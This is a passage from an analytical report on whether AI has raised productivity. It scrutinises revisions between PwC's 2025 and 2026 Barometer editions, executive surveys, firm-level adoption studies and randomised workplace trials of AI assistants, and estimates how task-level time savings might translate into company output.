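The 2024 result can hardly show an effect of generative AI, because the data end in 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. PwC argued that AI was raising productivity sooner than computers had, and pointed out that demand for AI specialists had outpaced demand for other workers since 2016. But not many companies were using older kinds of AI by then. The pandemic more likely explains much of the gap. PwC notes that it reduced productivity between 2020 and 2022. Lockdowns hit shops, restaurants and transport harder than banks and software developers, whose staff could work from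 home.

### The same years in two editions

The 2025 and 2026 editions both report growth in revenue per employee from 2018 to each of 2022, 2023 and 2024. Their figures differ widely, even though both come from Orbis.

| Growth since 2018 | Most exposed, 2025 edition | Least exposed, 2025 edition | Gap (points) | Most exposed, 2026 edition | Least exposed, 2026 edition | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
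| 2022 | 7.3% | 9.9% | −2.6 | 21.8% | 18.7% | 3.1 |
| 2023 | 15.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 | 23.7% | 20.4% | 3.3 |
| 2024 | 27.0% | 8.5% | 18.5 | 28.8% | 22.9% | 5.9 |

The reported growth gap between the most and least exposed groups for 2018 to 2024 shrank from 18.5 percentage points to 5.9. That 12.6-point change is larger than the 9.5-point gap PwC now reports for 2018 to 2025. All of the narrowing comes from the least exposed group, whose reported growth rose from 8.5% to 22.9%. The most exposed group's reported growth also rose slightly, which alone would have widened the gap.

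The timing of the growth also changed, which matters more for the argument about AI. About three-quarters of the most exposed group's growth came after 2022 in the 2025 edition (19.7 of 27.0 points), but only about a quarter did in the 2026 edition (7.0 of 28.8). Between 2022 and 2024, the first two years of generative AI, revenue per employee in the most exposed group rose relative to the least exposed group by about 20% in the 2025 edition and about 2% in the 2026 edition.

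PwC's 2024 edition showed exposed sectors ahead on productivity between 2018 and 2022, using a different measure from the 2026 report. The 2025 edition showed them behind for the same four years. It said they had gone from "laggards to leaders" in two years, which suggested that "investments in AI are paying off". The 2026 figures show them ahead for those four years again, and never behind in the years shown. The 2026 report still says that the most exposed companies have "leapt ahead" since 2022, which fits the 2025 figures better.

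The 2025 press release also exaggerated the change in productivity growth. PwC wrote that growth in the most exposed industries had "nearly quadrupled", from 7% to 27%. The first figure covers four years and the second covers six, so even at a constant annual rate, growth would have risen from 7.3% to about 11%. The acceleration in the 2025 data was still large, but comparing annual rates would have described it properly.

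The pay figures changed in a similar way. PwC first reported that staff cost per employee grew 16.7% from 2018 to 2024 in the most exposed industries and 7.9% in the least exposed, and concluded that wages were rising twice as fast in the most exposed. The 2026 figures for the same period are 19.1% and 15.8%, so the growth was only 1.2 times as fast.

PwC doesn't explain these revisions in its 2026 findings or full report, although it compares other results with earlier editions. It says the pay premium for AI skills rose to 62% from 57% "in last year's Barometer", though that edition put it at 56%. It also charts how much faster skills are changing in exposed jobs, with figures of 25%, 66% and 116% from successive editions. A similar chart for productivity would have shown the ratio falling from 4.8 to 3.2 to 1.4.

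### What PwC changed between 2025 and 2026

PwC published a methodology for both editions, and a comparison shows several changes.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set of companies with revenue of at least $50 million | 280,955 | 144,524 |
| Final productivity sample | 38,388 | 52,274 |
| Countries in the productivity sample | 14 | Not stated |
| Source of exposure scores | Original industry index from 2021, with US employment data | PwC's updated index, with UK employment data |
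| Years for which a company needed accounts | 2018 and 2023 | 2018 and 2024 or 2025 |
| Companies with extreme growth | 100 removed | None removed, growth rates capped |

The 27 countries and territories in the 2026 edition are the ones its job advertisements come from, and PwC doesn't list the countries its company accounts come from. PwC describes the starting set in both years as companies in Orbis with at least $50 million of revenue, but doesn't explain why the set halved. The final sample still grew by 36%, so at least 13,886 of the companies in the 2026 sample, more than a quarter, were not among the previous year's 38,388.

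These changes are documented, but PwC hasn't published how much each one contributed, so any explanation of the revised figures involves some guesswork. The 2025 methodology also doesn't match the results. PwC describes growth from 2018 to 2023 throughout the methodology, but its headline figure runs to 2024, and one filter refers to accounts from 2019 instead of 2018. These inconsistencies make it unclear how many companies the 27.0% and 8.5% are based on.

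Missing accounts may have distorted the figures for 2024. Accounts reach Orbis about two years late on average, and PwC published the 2025 edition five months after the end of 2024. It may have had 2024 accounts for an unusual selection of companies, and many more would have been available a year later. But late accounts are a poor explanation for the change in the 2022 figures. Most accounts for 2022 should have been in the database by 2025, yet the figure for the most exposed group's growth up to 2022 rose from 7.3% to 21.8% between the two editions.

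The new exposure index probably moved some sectors between groups, and even a few moves could affect the results if the sectors were large. PwC gave mining and hospitality as examples of the least exposed industries in 2025, and mining and waste treatment in 2026. PwC hasn't published the two lists side by side, so readers can't see whether hospitality left the bottom group or PwC chose a different example.

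PwC may also have changed how it weighted companies. In 2026, it divided them into quarters and pooled the revenue and staff of each quarter. The 2025 methodology describes calculations for both companies and sectors, but the published charts refer to "industries", which suggests that PwC used the sector results. PwC pooled revenue and staff within each sector but doesn't say how it then combined the sectors. If it took a simple average, a sector with five companies, the minimum it allowed, would have counted as much as one with thousands. A few small sectors with extreme results could then have raised the top group's 2025 figure and lowered the bottom group's.

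PwC's treatment of outliers is less likely to explain the revisions. For 2025, PwC removed the 100 companies that a statistical test identified as having the most abnormal growth, and it chose the number 100 by "an eye test" of the data. Those companies were only 0.3% of the sample, though a few very large ones could have affected a pooled total.

The 2026 figures are probably more reliable than the 2025 ones because they come from a larger sample and are easier to reconcile with inflation. The 2025 edition's figure of 7.3% growth in revenue per employee between 2018 and 2022 is lower than inflation in most countries over that period, which implies that real revenue per employee fell in the most exposed industries before ChatGPT. That is possible, especially if PwC converted sales into dollars while the dollar was strengthening, but it would be surprising for a group that includes software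 and finance.

PwC could find out what caused the revisions by changing one part of its method at a time. It could calculate growth from 2018 to 2024 for companies that appear in both samples, first with the old exposure scores and then with the new ones. Orbis suits this kind of check. The OECD's *Coverage and representativeness of Orbis data* finds the database more suitable for studying changes within firms. It also finds Orbis more suitable for studying top performers and multinationals than underperforming firms. If Orbis covers weak companies poorly, including different ones could also change a group's average without any change in the economy.

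### Evidence in PwC's favour

AI-exposed sectors had faster productivity growth in all three editions. The result held in both official statistics and company accounts, with either value added or revenue, and with both the original exposure index and PwC's update of it. The direction of the result is therefore more dependable than its size. However, the editions aren't independent tests, because all three measure growth from 2018 and count finance and technology as exposed. Anything else that helped those sectors would have affected every edition.

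The 2025 edition also reports productivity growth for all four quarters of PwC's exposure ranking, which the 2026 edition does not. Growth rose at every step, from 8.5% in the least exposed quarter to 14.3%, 15.7% and 27.0%. Pay growth also rose at each step, from 7.9% to 8.2%, 12.6% and 16.7%. This is the pattern to expect if AI raises productivity wherever people can use it.

Productivity growth doesn't rise evenly with exposure, though. The middle two quarters differ by only 1.4 points, while the top quarter is 11.3 points ahead of the next. Success in a few highly exposed industries, such as software publishing, could account for the larger gap. PwC also gave figures for all four quarters only for the full period to 2024. For 2022 and 2023 it showed just the top and bottom quarters, so we can't tell whether growth already rose with exposure before generative AI. And since the bottom quarter's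 figure later changed from 8.5% to 22.9%, the same pattern might not appear in the 2026 data.

### PwC's earlier statements on causation

In 2024 and 2025, PwC acknowledged beside its productivity results that they didn't prove an effect of AI, but the 2026 report has no such caveat beside the productivity result. In 2024, PwC wrote that "it is not possible to prove causation" and called the result "an intriguing pattern", although the chapter was headed "AI appears to be driving a productivity revolution". In 2025, PwC asked whether AI was really the cause and answered, "We can't prove causation with certainty", but it stated on the same report's summary page that AI "is making workers significantly more productive".

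PwC's publicity was bolder than its reports in 2024 too. PwC's *AI-exposed sectors experience productivity surge as AI jobs climb* (2024), the press release for the first edition, left out the caveat about causation and mentioned only in its footnotes that the data covered six sectors and ended in 2022.

The 2025 edition's main argument for AI was that growth had accelerated after ChatGPT appeared. In that edition, revenue per employee in the most exposed group grew by about 1.8% a year from 2018 to 2022 and by 8.8% a year over the next two years. In the 2026 figures, growth slowed from 5.1% a year to 2.8% over the same periods, so PwC can no longer cite an acceleration, though it can still cite a widening lead over the least exposed companies.

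In a note under the 2024 productivity chart, PwC wrote that if AI was raising productivity, the stronger growth in exposed sectors should "continue or accelerate in 2023". It hadn't yet received the OECD figures for that year, and it dropped the OECD measure from the next edition. In the company accounts used for the 2025 edition, revenue per employee rose by about 7.2% in the most exposed group in 2023 and fell by 0.8% in the least exposed, so the prediction held. In those used for the 2026 edition, it rose by about 1.5% in both groups, and the exposed companies didn't grow noticeably faster until 2024.

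## Surveys and studies of companies that use AI

The company accounts PwC analysed don't record which companies use AI. Other researchers have asked companies directly, and some have compared the answers with the companies' productivity. Most executives report no effect so far. Studies of adoption disagree about whether AI has raised productivity. A recent European study estimated a 4% gain, which would probably explain only about a third of the productivity gap that has opened in PwC's data since 2022.

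### What executives report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They asked how AI had affected each executive's firm over the previous three years, almost the same period in which PwC's gap widened. Of the executives, 89% reported no effect on labour productivity, which the researchers defined as sales per employee, as PwC does. More than 90% reported no effect on employment.

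These answers are hard to reconcile with AI having caused the whole 5% relative rise in PwC's accounts. If only 11% of companies gained anything, their average gain would have to be about 45% to raise the overall average by 5% (5 ÷ 0.11). The share that gained may be higher in highly exposed sectors, but even if it were 30%, their average gain would have to be about 17%. This calculation counts all companies equally, whereas the largest ones dominate PwC's totals, so big gains at a few very large companies could also produce the 5%.

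However, executives who report no effect from AI may be wrong. A distributor, for example, might see that its sales per employee rose by 9% in three years, but not that they would have risen by 7% without AI. The executives in the survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and many may know little about what it does for their staff.

The executives expect larger but still modest gains over the next three years, predicting that AI will raise productivity by an average of 1.4%, or by 2.25% in the United States. Executives in information and communications are among the most optimistic, which fits PwC's ranking of sectors. But nearly half of the expected gain comes from employing fewer people, since executives overall predict that output will rise by 0.8% and employment will fall by 0.7%. PwC, by contrast, argues that companies are using AI to grow and hire. The American employees in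 the survey were closer to PwC's view, predicting that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

### PwC's own surveys

PwC has run three surveys on the subject. In its *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026), it asked chief executives how AI had affected their revenue and costs. It surveyed some of them again a few months later for *CEO confidence holds as AI gains shift* (2026). For the AI performance study, which Atkinson and colleagues describe, it asked a separate group of executives how much their companies had gained from AI.

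| | Chief executive survey | Follow-up | AI performance study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories | 351 of those chief executives | 1,217 executives at director level or above |
| Dates | 30 September to 10 November 2025 | 15 May to 22 June 2026 | October and November 2025 |
| Companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | 28% | Not stated | 76% |
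| Meaning of a gain | Higher revenue or lower costs because of AI in the past 12 months | Higher revenue or lower costs because of AI | Revenue gains and cost savings due to AI, adjusted for sector |
| Main result | 30% had higher revenue, 26% had lower costs and 56% had neither | 51% had moved between a positive, a negative and no effect | 20% of companies had 74% of the gains |

In the Barometer, PwC cites the 8% of chief executives who reported more than a slight increase in revenue as support for its superstar finding. The survey supports PwC's view that most companies have gained little, but it is weaker support for the view that a few have gained a great deal. PwC doesn't define "slight" in the Barometer, and an increase can be more than slight and still be far smaller than the superstars' 163%. The shares don't match well either, because if 8% of the most exposed companies had more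 than a slight increase, and all of them were superstars, they would still make up less than half of the superstar fifth.

The survey could also have missed many small gains. PwC counted only changes of 2% or more, according to Search Engine Journal's *56% Of CEOs Report No Revenue Gains From AI*, so a chief executive whose company earned an extra 1.5% because of AI should have reported no increase. If every highly exposed company had gained 1.5% a year for three years, their revenue would be about 4.6% higher, close to the relative rise in PwC's accounts, yet the survey would have shown no gains. That would support PwC's claim that AI raised productivity but contradict its claim that a few companies account for most of the benefit. It would also be harder to reconcile with the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, because executives are more likely to notice a gain of 4.6% over three years than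 a gain of 1.5% in a single year.

AI had also raised costs at 22% of the companies. PwC's productivity measure, revenue per employee, doesn't reflect such costs, so those companies could still count as successes.

In this survey, 12% of companies had both higher revenue and lower costs. PwC's best argument is that 44% of these companies had applied AI extensively to their products, services and customer experiences, compared with 17% of the others. In a press release on the survey, PwC says companies with strong "AI foundations", such as suitable technology and rules for responsible use, were three times as likely to report meaningful financial returns. PwC adjusted its analysis for sector, company size and geography, so the comparison is fairer than the one in the Barometer.

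PwC used a statistical method designed to estimate cause and effect, and it says the results are valid only if nothing outside the model affects both things it compares. Good management probably breaks that condition, since it can lead companies both to use AI early and to sell more. PwC adjusted for the chief executive's time in the job, among other factors, but not for the quality of management.

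### How PwC measured the leaders' gains

The finding that 20% of companies had 74% of the gains shows how unequal the gains were, but not how large they were. If AI had added 1% to revenue on average, the leaders would have gained 3.7% and the others about 0.3%. If the average gain had been 10%, the leaders would have gained 37%. Both averages would produce the same 74% figure, and the study doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

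PwC also adjusted each company's gains to compare them with the median, or middle, company in the same sector. This prevents software companies from leading the ranking just because AI suits their sector. But PwC doesn't explain how it made the adjustment, and the method can change the result. If five companies have gains of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 10%, the best one has half of the total. Dividing every gain by the median of 3% leaves its share at half. Subtracting the median instead turns the gains into −2, −1, 0, 1 and 7, which gives the best company seven-eighths of the gains above zero.

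The study's other main result is that the companies with the highest "AI fitness" performed 7.2 times as well as the rest. PwC calculated fitness from executives' answers about 60 management and investment practices. The same executive rated the practices and estimated the gains, so an optimistic executive could easily exaggerate both. Fit companies may well gain more from AI, but PwC would need figures from company accounts to show by how much.

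### Whether the same companies keep gaining

In PwC's follow-up survey, about eight months after the main survey, 51% of the chief executives gave a different answer on whether AI had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect. This suggests that many companies' gains from AI don't last, although they should if those companies have learned to use it much better than others.

If companies' answers to the two surveys were unrelated, about 61% would have changed their answer. This assumes that in each survey a third reported a positive effect, a sixth a negative one and the rest none, which is roughly what PwC found. The actual figure isn't much lower, so a company's first answer did little to predict its second. Either the gains are often short-lived or chief executives can't estimate them reliably. Neither explanation supports PwC's account of its superstars, although the few companies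 with large gains may be more stable than the rest.

PwC says the overall picture hadn't changed much, but the type of gain had. In the follow-up, 18% of chief executives reported only lower costs, 4% only higher revenue and 9% both. The total share with lower costs, 27%, was about the same as before, but the share with higher revenue was 13%, compared with 30% in the main survey. PwC weighted the main results by the size of each country's economy and doesn't mention doing so for the follow-up, so part of the drop may come from a different mix of countries. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the margin of error for a figure of 13% from 351 people is about 4 points. The later answers suggest companies were gaining more from saving money than from growth, whereas PwC's explanation for the superstars depends on growth.

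### Why adopters are hard to compare with other companies

Researchers can avoid relying on executives' estimates by asking only whether a company uses AI and measuring its productivity separately. But companies that adopt AI often differed from others before they adopted it. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI. Companies that use AI would therefore look more productive than those that don't, even if AI had no effect on productivity.

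*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses PwC's measure, revenue per employee, to compare large American companies with different levels of AI adoption between 2016 and 2025. Companies that had adopted more AI didn't consistently have higher revenue per employee. The paper suggests that the gains may not have arrived yet, or that companies outside the technology sector find AI more attractive when their employees are less productive, which would bias the comparison against AI. The paper compares levels of revenue per employee, whereas PwC compares growth, so the two results can both be correct.

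*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026), a review of 44 recent studies of AI in firms, reports that effects on productivity are positive on average but still limited, and that estimates vary substantially. The measured share of firms using AI also depends on how the survey question defines use. In one American survey, 7% of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, while 17% said they used it in any part of the business.

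Castellacci argues that researchers should study individual uses of AI instead of whole companies. One bank might give its staff a chatbot for drafting emails while another rebuilds its lending process around AI, and a survey would count both as adopters. An average effect across such companies may not describe any of them well. Only four of the 44 studies recorded what companies wanted AI to achieve, so most can't distinguish attempts to cut costs from attempts to grow. PwC bases its advice on that distinction.

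### A 4% gain at European firms

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) offers PwC the most support of the European studies. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank estimate in it that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average. They combined an annual survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States with company accounts from Orbis, the database PwC used. The survey leaves out financial firms. Firms count as adopters if they use big data analytics and AI, so the estimate includes some older tools.

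To account for better companies adopting AI first, the researchers matched each European firm with American firms in the same sector that were similar in size, innovation, investment, management and use of outside finance. They then used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI in place of the European firm's own decision to adopt.

For example, if 40% of American machinery makers of a certain type use AI and 20% of American food producers of a certain type do, the method treats similar European machinery makers as more likely to adopt AI than similar European food producers. A talented manager at an Italian machinery maker can't change the American figure. Early adoption by well-run companies therefore doesn't skew the comparison, provided that American adoption has no other connection with European productivity.

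That condition may not hold completely. If American firms of a certain type adopt AI because demand for their products is growing, similar European firms may be growing for the same reason. PwC's exposure scores have a related weakness, because they also describe a type of company. But Aldasoro and colleagues matched firms much more closely than PwC did and adjusted for country, sector, year and the firms' finances.

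The small American sample adds some uncertainty. If a European firm had 20 American matches, six of which used AI, its estimated adoption rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Such errors matter less across thousands of firms than for any single one, but the same 800 American firms supply all the matches, which limits how much the errors average out.

The study also supports parts of PwC's account of jobs and pay. Employment didn't fall at firms that adopted AI, and their workers earned higher wages. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, which helps PwC's case because its sample excludes companies with revenue below $50 million. However, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* attributes the gains to capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment or software. Some of the 4% is therefore a return on money the firms had to spend.

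### Initial losses at American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in the short term. The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau on a survey of factories in 2021, before generative AI became common. Plant managers reported whether they used AI for tasks such as quality control and sales forecasting, and whether they used technologies such as machine vision. About 23% of plants used some AI. The researchers combined the answers into an index of how much AI each plant used.

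In their first set of results, a simple comparison showed that plants using more AI produced more value added. When the researchers compared plants of similar size in the same industry, that advantage was no longer statistically significant. After they also adjusted for management practices, age and capital, the relationship became negative. A plant with AI use one standard deviation higher had total factor productivity 1.33% lower, a statistically significant difference.

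The researchers then looked for a reason to adopt AI that was unrelated to how well a plant performed, using managers' answers about what held AI back. About 12% named a lack of AI expertise, and plants without this problem used about 8% more AI. If AI expertise affected productivity only through AI use, any difference in productivity between the two groups of plants would be an effect of AI. With this method, the researchers estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in AI use reduced productivity by roughly 44%.

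The figure is so large because the two sets of plants differed very little in AI use, so the method multiplies any difference in their productivity. If the 8% means 0.08 of a standard deviation, plants that didn't lack expertise were only about 5% less productive, and the calculation turns that into 44%. The researchers tried to rule out other causes by adjusting for the share of graduates and for management practices. They also warn that the result applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise. Plants that were ready for AI and would have adopted it anyway probably lost much less.

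As a further check, the study followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and compared each with its own past, which removes the effect of permanent differences between firms. It reports negative average effects on productivity across a range of methods. The evidence that AI use initially lowered productivity at these manufacturers is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the loss remains very uncertain.

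The longer-term results are better. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% higher employment growth, in a period when manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. Like PwC's figures, these results cover only businesses that survived, so they may overstate the benefits of adopting early.

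Manufacturing ranks low in PwC's exposure index, and machine vision systems have little in common with chatbots. The study is therefore better evidence of when gains from AI arrive than of how much an insurer gained from AI after 2022.

### Why gains take time

Economists call this pattern of early losses followed by gains a productivity J-curve, because a graph of it dips before it rises. McElheran says in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* that "AI isn't plug-and-play". A factory might install a system that learns the best settings for a machine by trying different ones, some of which produce less than the old settings did. Managers may also keep the old production line running in case the new one fails, or hold more half-finished goods in stock because they can't yet predict how quickly each stage will work.

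McElheran and colleagues observed several of these costs in factories that used more AI, which held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff in the short term. Older plants lost the most. About half of their loss came from giving up management practices that had worked well, such as regularly reviewing production problems with the workers who dealt with them.

Offices also have to reorganise. Castellacci describes how KPMG, one of PwC's competitors, bought an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone. KPMG then had to choose which of three million documents from its past projects to give the assistant. Coding errors reportedly fell by half and consultants saved about 90 minutes a day, but much of the value came from selecting the documents rather than buying the assistant. PwC similarly found in its *AI Performance survey April 2026* (2026) that the leading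 companies were twice as likely as others to redesign their workflows around AI instead of just adding tools.

For example, a company might lose 5% of its output in its first year with AI because staff are in training or rewriting procedures, then produce 4% more each year than it would have without AI. After two years it would still be behind by 1% of a year's output, and it would come out ahead only in the third year. If many firms adopted AI in 2023 or 2024, their executives could truthfully have told Yotzov and colleagues in late 2025 that it had made no difference so far.

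A delay between adopting AI and benefiting from it would also fit the late widening of PwC's gap, but companies didn't all adopt AI at once. If 20% of the companies in a group gain 4%, another 10% have just started and lose 5%, and the rest are unchanged, the average gain is only 0.3%. Losses among new adopters should therefore have held back the most exposed group in 2024 and 2025 as well, when AI use was still spreading.

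PwC's measure, revenue per employee, captures only some of these costs. It falls when a company hires its own specialists or takes staff away from paying work, and stays lower until sales catch up. Paying outside consultants doesn't reduce it, so it can show a gain earlier than value added would.

### How the estimates compare with PwC's gap

To compare these estimates with the 5% relative rise in PwC's accounts, we need to know how many companies in each group use AI. The table multiplies each effect by 40 points, the difference between the rates assumed earlier for the most exposed companies (55%) and the least exposed (15%). Executives predicted an average gain across all firms, so the table divides their forecasts by 69%, the share of firms that use AI.

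| Source of the estimate | Gain at a company that uses AI | Relative rise it would produce between PwC's groups |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' forecast for the next three years, four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | about 2% | 0.8% |
| Executives' forecast for the next three years, United States (Yotzov and colleagues) | about 3.3% | 1.3% |
| European firms (Aldasoro and colleagues) | 4% | 1.6% |
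| Gain needed to explain PwC's accounts, 2022–2025 | 12.5% | 5% |

The European estimate would account for about a third of the rise. Different rates of AI use can't explain the rest, because a 4% gain would produce a relative rise of only 4% even if all the most exposed companies used AI and none of the least exposed did. The American factory study doesn't fit in the table because it measures how much AI a plant used, but the short-term losses it found would make the rise harder to explain.

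Larger gains are possible because PwC's totals mostly reflect very large companies, which may gain more than the average European firm, and because companies that adopted generative AI after 2022 may have benefited more than users of older tools. If the effect were twice the European estimate, AI use would account for 3.2 percentage points of the 5% relative rise. Executives don't expect average gains that large even in the next three years, so much of the rise probably has other causes, such as growing sales at the companies that supply AI.

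## Experiments that measure AI's effect on work

Experiments randomly assign who gets AI, whereas companies normally choose whether to adopt it. In most workplace trials, AI saved time on particular tasks, though in one prominent trial it slowed people down. Time savings of the size measured could explain part of the 5% relative rise in PwC's accounts since 2022, or all of it under generous assumptions.

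### Why random assignment matters

Suppose an insurer randomly chooses 500 of its 1,000 claims handlers to get an AI assistant. The two groups will have roughly the same mix of experience, talent and difficult claims, and will also be similar in ways that nobody thought to measure. A storm that doubles the number of claims will affect both groups. If the handlers with the assistant then settle 8% more claims than the others, the cause is either the assistant or chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance would usually produce.

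AI exposure wasn't randomly assigned across the sectors PwC compared, so other differences between them, as well as chance, could explain the gap in productivity growth.

Trials often report two results because some people who are randomly given access to a tool don't use it. The effect of access is the difference in average output between everyone who was offered the tool and everyone who wasn't. The effect of use is the average gain among people who used the tool, assuming that they account for the whole difference. If access raises output by 2% and 40% of the people with access use the tool, the effect of use is 5% (2 ÷ 0.40). An employer that buys a licence for everyone would gain 2% in this example.

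### Customer support

The Chinese online retailer Alibaba tested an AI assistant on 5,940 customer service agents for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it, and agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestion. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to the assistant shortened the average chat by 1.1%, or about six seconds, a statistically significant reduction. Using the assistant, rather than just having access to it, shortened chats by 4.2%.

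Customers gave slightly higher ratings, but they were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Alibaba hadn't changed its rules on refunds and exchanges, so agents could identify a problem sooner but had no new solutions to offer. Among the fifth of agents who had the best ratings before the trial, ratings fell and more customers came back. The researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted how these agents switched between simultaneous chats. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, so the trial doesn't show how AI affects more experienced staff.

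*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), an earlier study, found a much larger gain. It covered 5,172 agents who provided technical support for a large American software company. In 2020 and 2021, the company introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Agents with access resolved 15.2% more problems per hour, partly because their chats were shorter and they handled more of them at once. The least skilled agents gained about 30%, while the most skilled gained little and the quality of their work fell slightly.

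Managers decided which agents got the assistant first, except in a randomised pilot with about 50 workers. The researchers compared each agent's improvement with that of agents who didn't have the assistant yet, so the estimate would be too high if managers had picked people who were already improving. To check for this, the researchers replaced each agent's start date with the date when the first person on their team got access. The estimated gain rose to about 28%, so managers' choices probably didn't inflate the original result, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

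The type of work may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The software company's chats lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time diagnosing a technical fault. Alibaba's chats lasted less than eight minutes and followed standard procedures.

### Software development

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran trials of GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it mainly suggested completions for the code a programmer was typing. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers. Those who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks per week, measured by the number of code changes they submitted for review.

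The 95% confidence interval for the combined gain is wide, from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture had abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate was −39%, but this was too imprecise to show whether Copilot had done any harm. Including that trial lowers the combined gain to 21%. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

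METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found the opposite effect with newer tools. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), its researchers asked 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

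That slowdown probably no longer applies. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, while 47 new recruits took 4% less. Neither result is statistically significant. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits.

METR believes the true savings are probably larger because the developers who benefit most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. It calls the new data "only very weak evidence" of how much AI now speeds up developers.

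Evidence from companies is scarce even for programming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of developers' productivity, of which seven took place in laboratories and only three in companies.

### Office work

Microsoft tested its 365 Copilot, which summarises meetings and drafts emails and documents, on 7,137 workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that access reduced email time by 1.3 hours a week (confidence interval about 0.9 to 1.7 hours). People who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time.

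The trial found no significant change in the time spent in meetings or the number of documents completed. Workers also answered about as many emails as before. The researchers suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting or redistribute work. Few of the participants' close colleagues had Copilot.

In a later version of the paper, which concentrates on the second half of the six-month trial, Dillon and colleagues report that the 80% of workers who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers still found no change in the amount or mix of work. The trial therefore shows that AI saved time but not that it raised output. The software did not record what people wrote, so the researchers could have missed an improvement in quality.

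### From a task to a company

We can compare the studies by converting their results into time saved per task. For example, someone who completes 26% more tasks in the same hours spends 21% less time on each task (1 − 1 ÷ 1.26).

| Study | Period of the tools | Result with AI | Time saved per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | 2020–21 | 15.2% more problems resolved per hour | 13% |
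| Cui and colleagues, programming | 2022–23 | 26% more tasks per week | 21% |
| Dillon and colleagues, email, regular users | 2023–24 | 31% less time | 31% |
| Ni and colleagues, customer support | Early 2024 | 4.2% shorter chats | 4% |
| Becker and colleagues, programming | Early 2025 | 19% more time | −19% |
| METR, programming, original developers | Late 2025 | 18% less time | 18% |
| METR, programming, new recruits | Late 2025 | 4% less time | 4% |

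Most of these tools are now out of date, but they date from the same years as the company accounts PwC analysed. Newer tools may save more time without having contributed to the productivity gap PwC found.

A company saves a much smaller share of its total working time, because AI doesn't suit every task and people don't use it for every task it suits. The calculation is:

Working time saved = share of time in suitable tasks × share of that work done with AI × time saved when people use AI

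Suppose that suitable tasks take up 30% of working time, people use AI for half of that work, and AI cuts the time that half takes by 30%. The company then saves 4.5% of its working time (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.30). If staff use the saved time as productively as the rest, output rises by about 4.7% (1 ÷ 0.955 = 1.047). The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Time in suitable tasks | Share done with AI | Time saved with AI | Total working time saved | Change in output |
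|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 30% | 4.5% | +4.7% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 9.0% | +9.9% |
| 30% | 25% | 30% | 2.3% | +2.3% |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 2.3% | +2.3% |
| 30% | 50% | −19% | −2.9% | −2.8% |

The first row assumes a saving of 30% and AI use in half of all suitable work, which are both generous for the years up to 2025. Only the email result in the Copilot trial reached a saving of 30%. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that fewer than half of American workers use generative AI within most occupations and tasks. Those who use it for a task may not use it every time. At Alibaba, agents with access to the assistant used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats.

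### Why revenue may rise by less

A company earns nothing extra from saved time unless its staff put that time to use. In the Copilot trial, about 0.3 of the 1.3 hours saved each week came from spending less time on email outside normal working hours. Workers benefited from freer evenings, but their employers didn't necessarily get more work done.

Someone also has to check what AI produces. If AI cuts the time to write a report from 60 minutes to 20, but a manager then spends 25 minutes looking for errors, the company saves 15 minutes instead of 40. A study that measures only the writer's time would overstate the savings.

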